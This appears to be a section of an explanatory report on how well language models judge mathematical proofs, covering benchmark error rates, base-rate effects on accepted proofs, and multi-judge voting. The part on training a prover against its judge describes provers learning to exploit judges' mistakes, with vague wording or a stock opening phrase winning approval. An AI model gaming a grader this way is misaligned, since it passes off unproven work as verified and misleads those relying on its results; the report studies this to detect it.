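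There is little evidence for research mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested judges on 21 proofs. Ordinary judges missed the planted flaws and objected to standard notation in valid proofs. A system that checked each step separately found the fatal error in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. Human experts also have trouble at this level. *IMProofBench* (2025), which collects research-level problems, reports that a second human grader sometimes marked a solution wrong because they didn't know of a theorem it cited.

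IMO-GradingBench and the Open Proof Corpus both include geometry, but the published scores for judges combine all subjects. In one part of the Open Proof Corpus, geometry had the highest share of incorrect proofs, but that reflects the models that wrote the proofs, not the judges. Geometry may also be hard for judges. Even human experts missed errors about degenerate figures and the order of points in the *MechGeo* audit, and a model that reads only the text has no figure to compare with the argument.

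All these judges are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the best current models may do better.

### Where judges go wrong

Weak judges accept almost anything that reads like a proof. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 judges on 1,860 expert-labelled steps from 200 solutions by leading models. The published scores for GPT-4.1 imply that it accepted about 98 per cent of the correct steps but caught only 14 per cent of the wrong ones.

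GPT-5 did much better. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect items, was 86.5 per cent for single steps and 89.7 per cent for whole solutions. The figure fell to 70.6 per cent when it had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none, so a judge can reject a bad solution without finding out what is wrong with it.

Kong and colleagues compared each judge's reasons with the experts' notes. GPT-5.5 rejected 73 per cent of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55 per cent for sound reasons. So about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 74 had faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument, and another 25 had structural faults, such as a missing part.

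A gap is especially easy to miss when the conclusion is true, because the judge can fill it in. Naik and colleagues saw GPT-OSS-120B supply a missing justification itself and then pass the proof. In other cases, the model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. A judge could also pass the faulty step in the isosceles example from the previous section by supplying the missing justification.

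One of their remedies uses this habit. They prompt the judge to repair the proof first and then to mark it wrong if the repair was more than trivial. The strictest single prompt found the annotated error in 108 of 140 faulty proofs, while 12 prompts together found nearly all of them. Those 12 also rejected many correct proofs, so the researchers built a second set for general use, which accepts a proof if at least 8 of 12 verdicts are favourable. On one collection, the second set raised the balanced accuracy of a small model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent.

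Judges can also be too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in Kong and colleagues' test, and in 94 of those cases it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation, as a serious error.

The evidence that judges favour their own style is weaker. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge their own and each other's proofs, and three were least accurate on their own. The model o3 judged 76.9 per cent of its own proofs correctly, and 84 to 88 per cent of each other model's. Grayzel looked for the same effect in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This judge was stricter than the human graders with every model's proofs. It was slightly less strict with those of an older DeepSeek model, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Using a judge from a different developer still seems sensible, because a model may well overlook its own mistake when it rereads the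 proof.

### How many accepted proofs are wrong?

The answer depends on how many of the submitted proofs are valid, as well as on the judge. Suppose that 20 per cent are valid, and that the judge accepts 95 per cent of the valid proofs and 10 per cent of the invalid ones. Out of 1,000 submissions:

- 200 are valid, and the judge accepts 190 of them.
- 800 are invalid, and the judge accepts 80 of them.

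The judge accepts 270 proofs, of which 80, or about 30 per cent, are invalid. If half the submissions were valid, the same judge would accept 475 valid proofs and 50 invalid ones, so fewer than 10 per cent of the accepted proofs would be invalid. If only 2 per cent were valid, as might happen with famous open problems, it would accept 19 valid proofs and 98 invalid ones, so more than 80 per cent of the accepted proofs would be invalid.

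These figures are realistic. Grayzel also tested judges on ProofBench, a collection of 435 model-written proofs, of which human experts passed 22 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86 per cent of the proofs the experts had passed and 11 per cent of those they had failed. The experts had failed 32 per cent of the proofs it accepted.

The next table applies the error rates from Kong and colleagues' test to a set of proofs, 20 per cent of which are valid. The team chose proofs that are hard to judge, so the last column is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

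| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that would be invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 27% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 51% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% | 72% |

Requiring several judges to agree reduces wrong acceptances. When Grayzel accepted a ProofBench solution only if three different models all passed it, the share of bad proofs among those accepted fell from 32 to 11 per cent. But the three models together also rejected 41 per cent of the good proofs.

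Repeated votes by one judge catch fewer invalid proofs than independent votes would, because the judge tends to accept the same ones each time. Kong and colleagues trained a judge that accepted 23 per cent of invalid proofs in a single pass. If its errors in different passes were independent, it would accept an invalid proof eight times out of eight with probability 0.23⁸, which is less than one in 100,000. In their test on 94 proofs, it accepted 15 per cent of the invalid ones in all eight passes. It also accepted 79 per cent of the valid proofs in all eight, compared with about 19 per cent if its errors had been independent.

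### Training a prover against its judge

Letting the prover try again makes the base-rate problem worse. Suppose the prover can't solve a problem, and each wrong attempt has a 10 per cent chance of passing the judge. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A system that revises its proof until the judge approves may end up with a better proof, or just with one whose error the judge fails to detect.

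Training a prover against a model judge can teach it to rely on the judge's mistakes. The prover receives a reward whenever the judge accepts its proof, so training strengthens whatever makes acceptance more likely. At first that may be mostly correct reasoning, but once the prover reaches problems it can't solve, vague wording at the difficult step may earn more reward than admitting a gap. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automatic judges used in training, reports that model judges tend to accept answers too readily and that a prover can often exploit this. For some judges, a single symbol or a stock opening phrase was enough to win approval.

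The DeepSeekMath-V2 developers tried to keep the judge able to check the prover's work as the prover improved. They trained a judge, used it to train the prover, and then trained the judge further on the improved prover's harder proofs. To label those proofs without human help, they used more computation to check each one. This should catch errors that the judge finds only some of the time. If the judge misses an error in every pass, the proof will still get the wrong label, and Kong and colleagues' eight-pass results suggest that such errors are common.

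The judge's own training also matters. Kong and colleagues first rewarded their judge only for the right verdict, then also for giving reasons that matched the experts' notes. The second version rejected 72 per cent of invalid proofs, compared with 67 per cent for the first.

Graders not involved in training can reveal whether a prover has learned to exploit the grader it was trained with. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system for solving competition problems. The paper relied on an automatic grader for most results but also had people grade two full runs. It treats any gap between the human and automatic grades as a possible sign that the system had exploited its grader.

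### Evidence, but not a certificate

The best argument for model judges is that they examine the proof as it was written. Lean never checked the false factorisation in Bastounis and colleagues' example, because the translator had replaced it. A model judge that reads the original might detect the error, and it can do this in any field, including those for which nobody has written formal definitions.

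Model judges can also be useful without being fully reliable. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems, and about 26 per cent were correct. When the same model graded the eight and chose one, the chosen proof was correct 36 per cent of the time. When it chose by comparing them in pairs, that rose to 47 per cent. Models can help human graders too. Graders of the Open Proof Corpus received a model's list of possible problems with each proof, without a verdict, and said the list made them faster and more accurate.

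The case against relying on language models as judges is that their verdicts can't replace a check of the proof. Grayzel states that these judges "cannot certify that a proof is correct". Even when three models had to agree to pass a solution, human graders had failed about one in seven of the IMO-GradingBench solutions that passed. The humans had given 32 of these 45 solutions 4 or 5 points out of 7, scores that the judges' scoring system didn't allow. Those 32 solutions had some merit, but they were incomplete and so didn't prove the result.

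Asking a stronger model doesn't establish who is right either. Grayzel gave GPT-5.5 a sample of 40 solutions on which the three judges and the human grader disagreed. Its verdict matched the human's in 22 cases and the judges' in 18. Many of these disputes were about standards, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Two judges who disagree may therefore only have different standards, whereas two people who multiply out the same cofactor identity can get different results only if one of them makes a mistake, which they can find.

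Readers can sometimes check a judge's rejection without relying on the judge. If a judge objects to the isosceles proof and gives the triangle with M = (1/2, 0) as a counterexample, anyone can calculate the lengths and confirm that the reason stated in the proof is not enough. But a reader who doubts a favourable verdict has to go through the whole proof.
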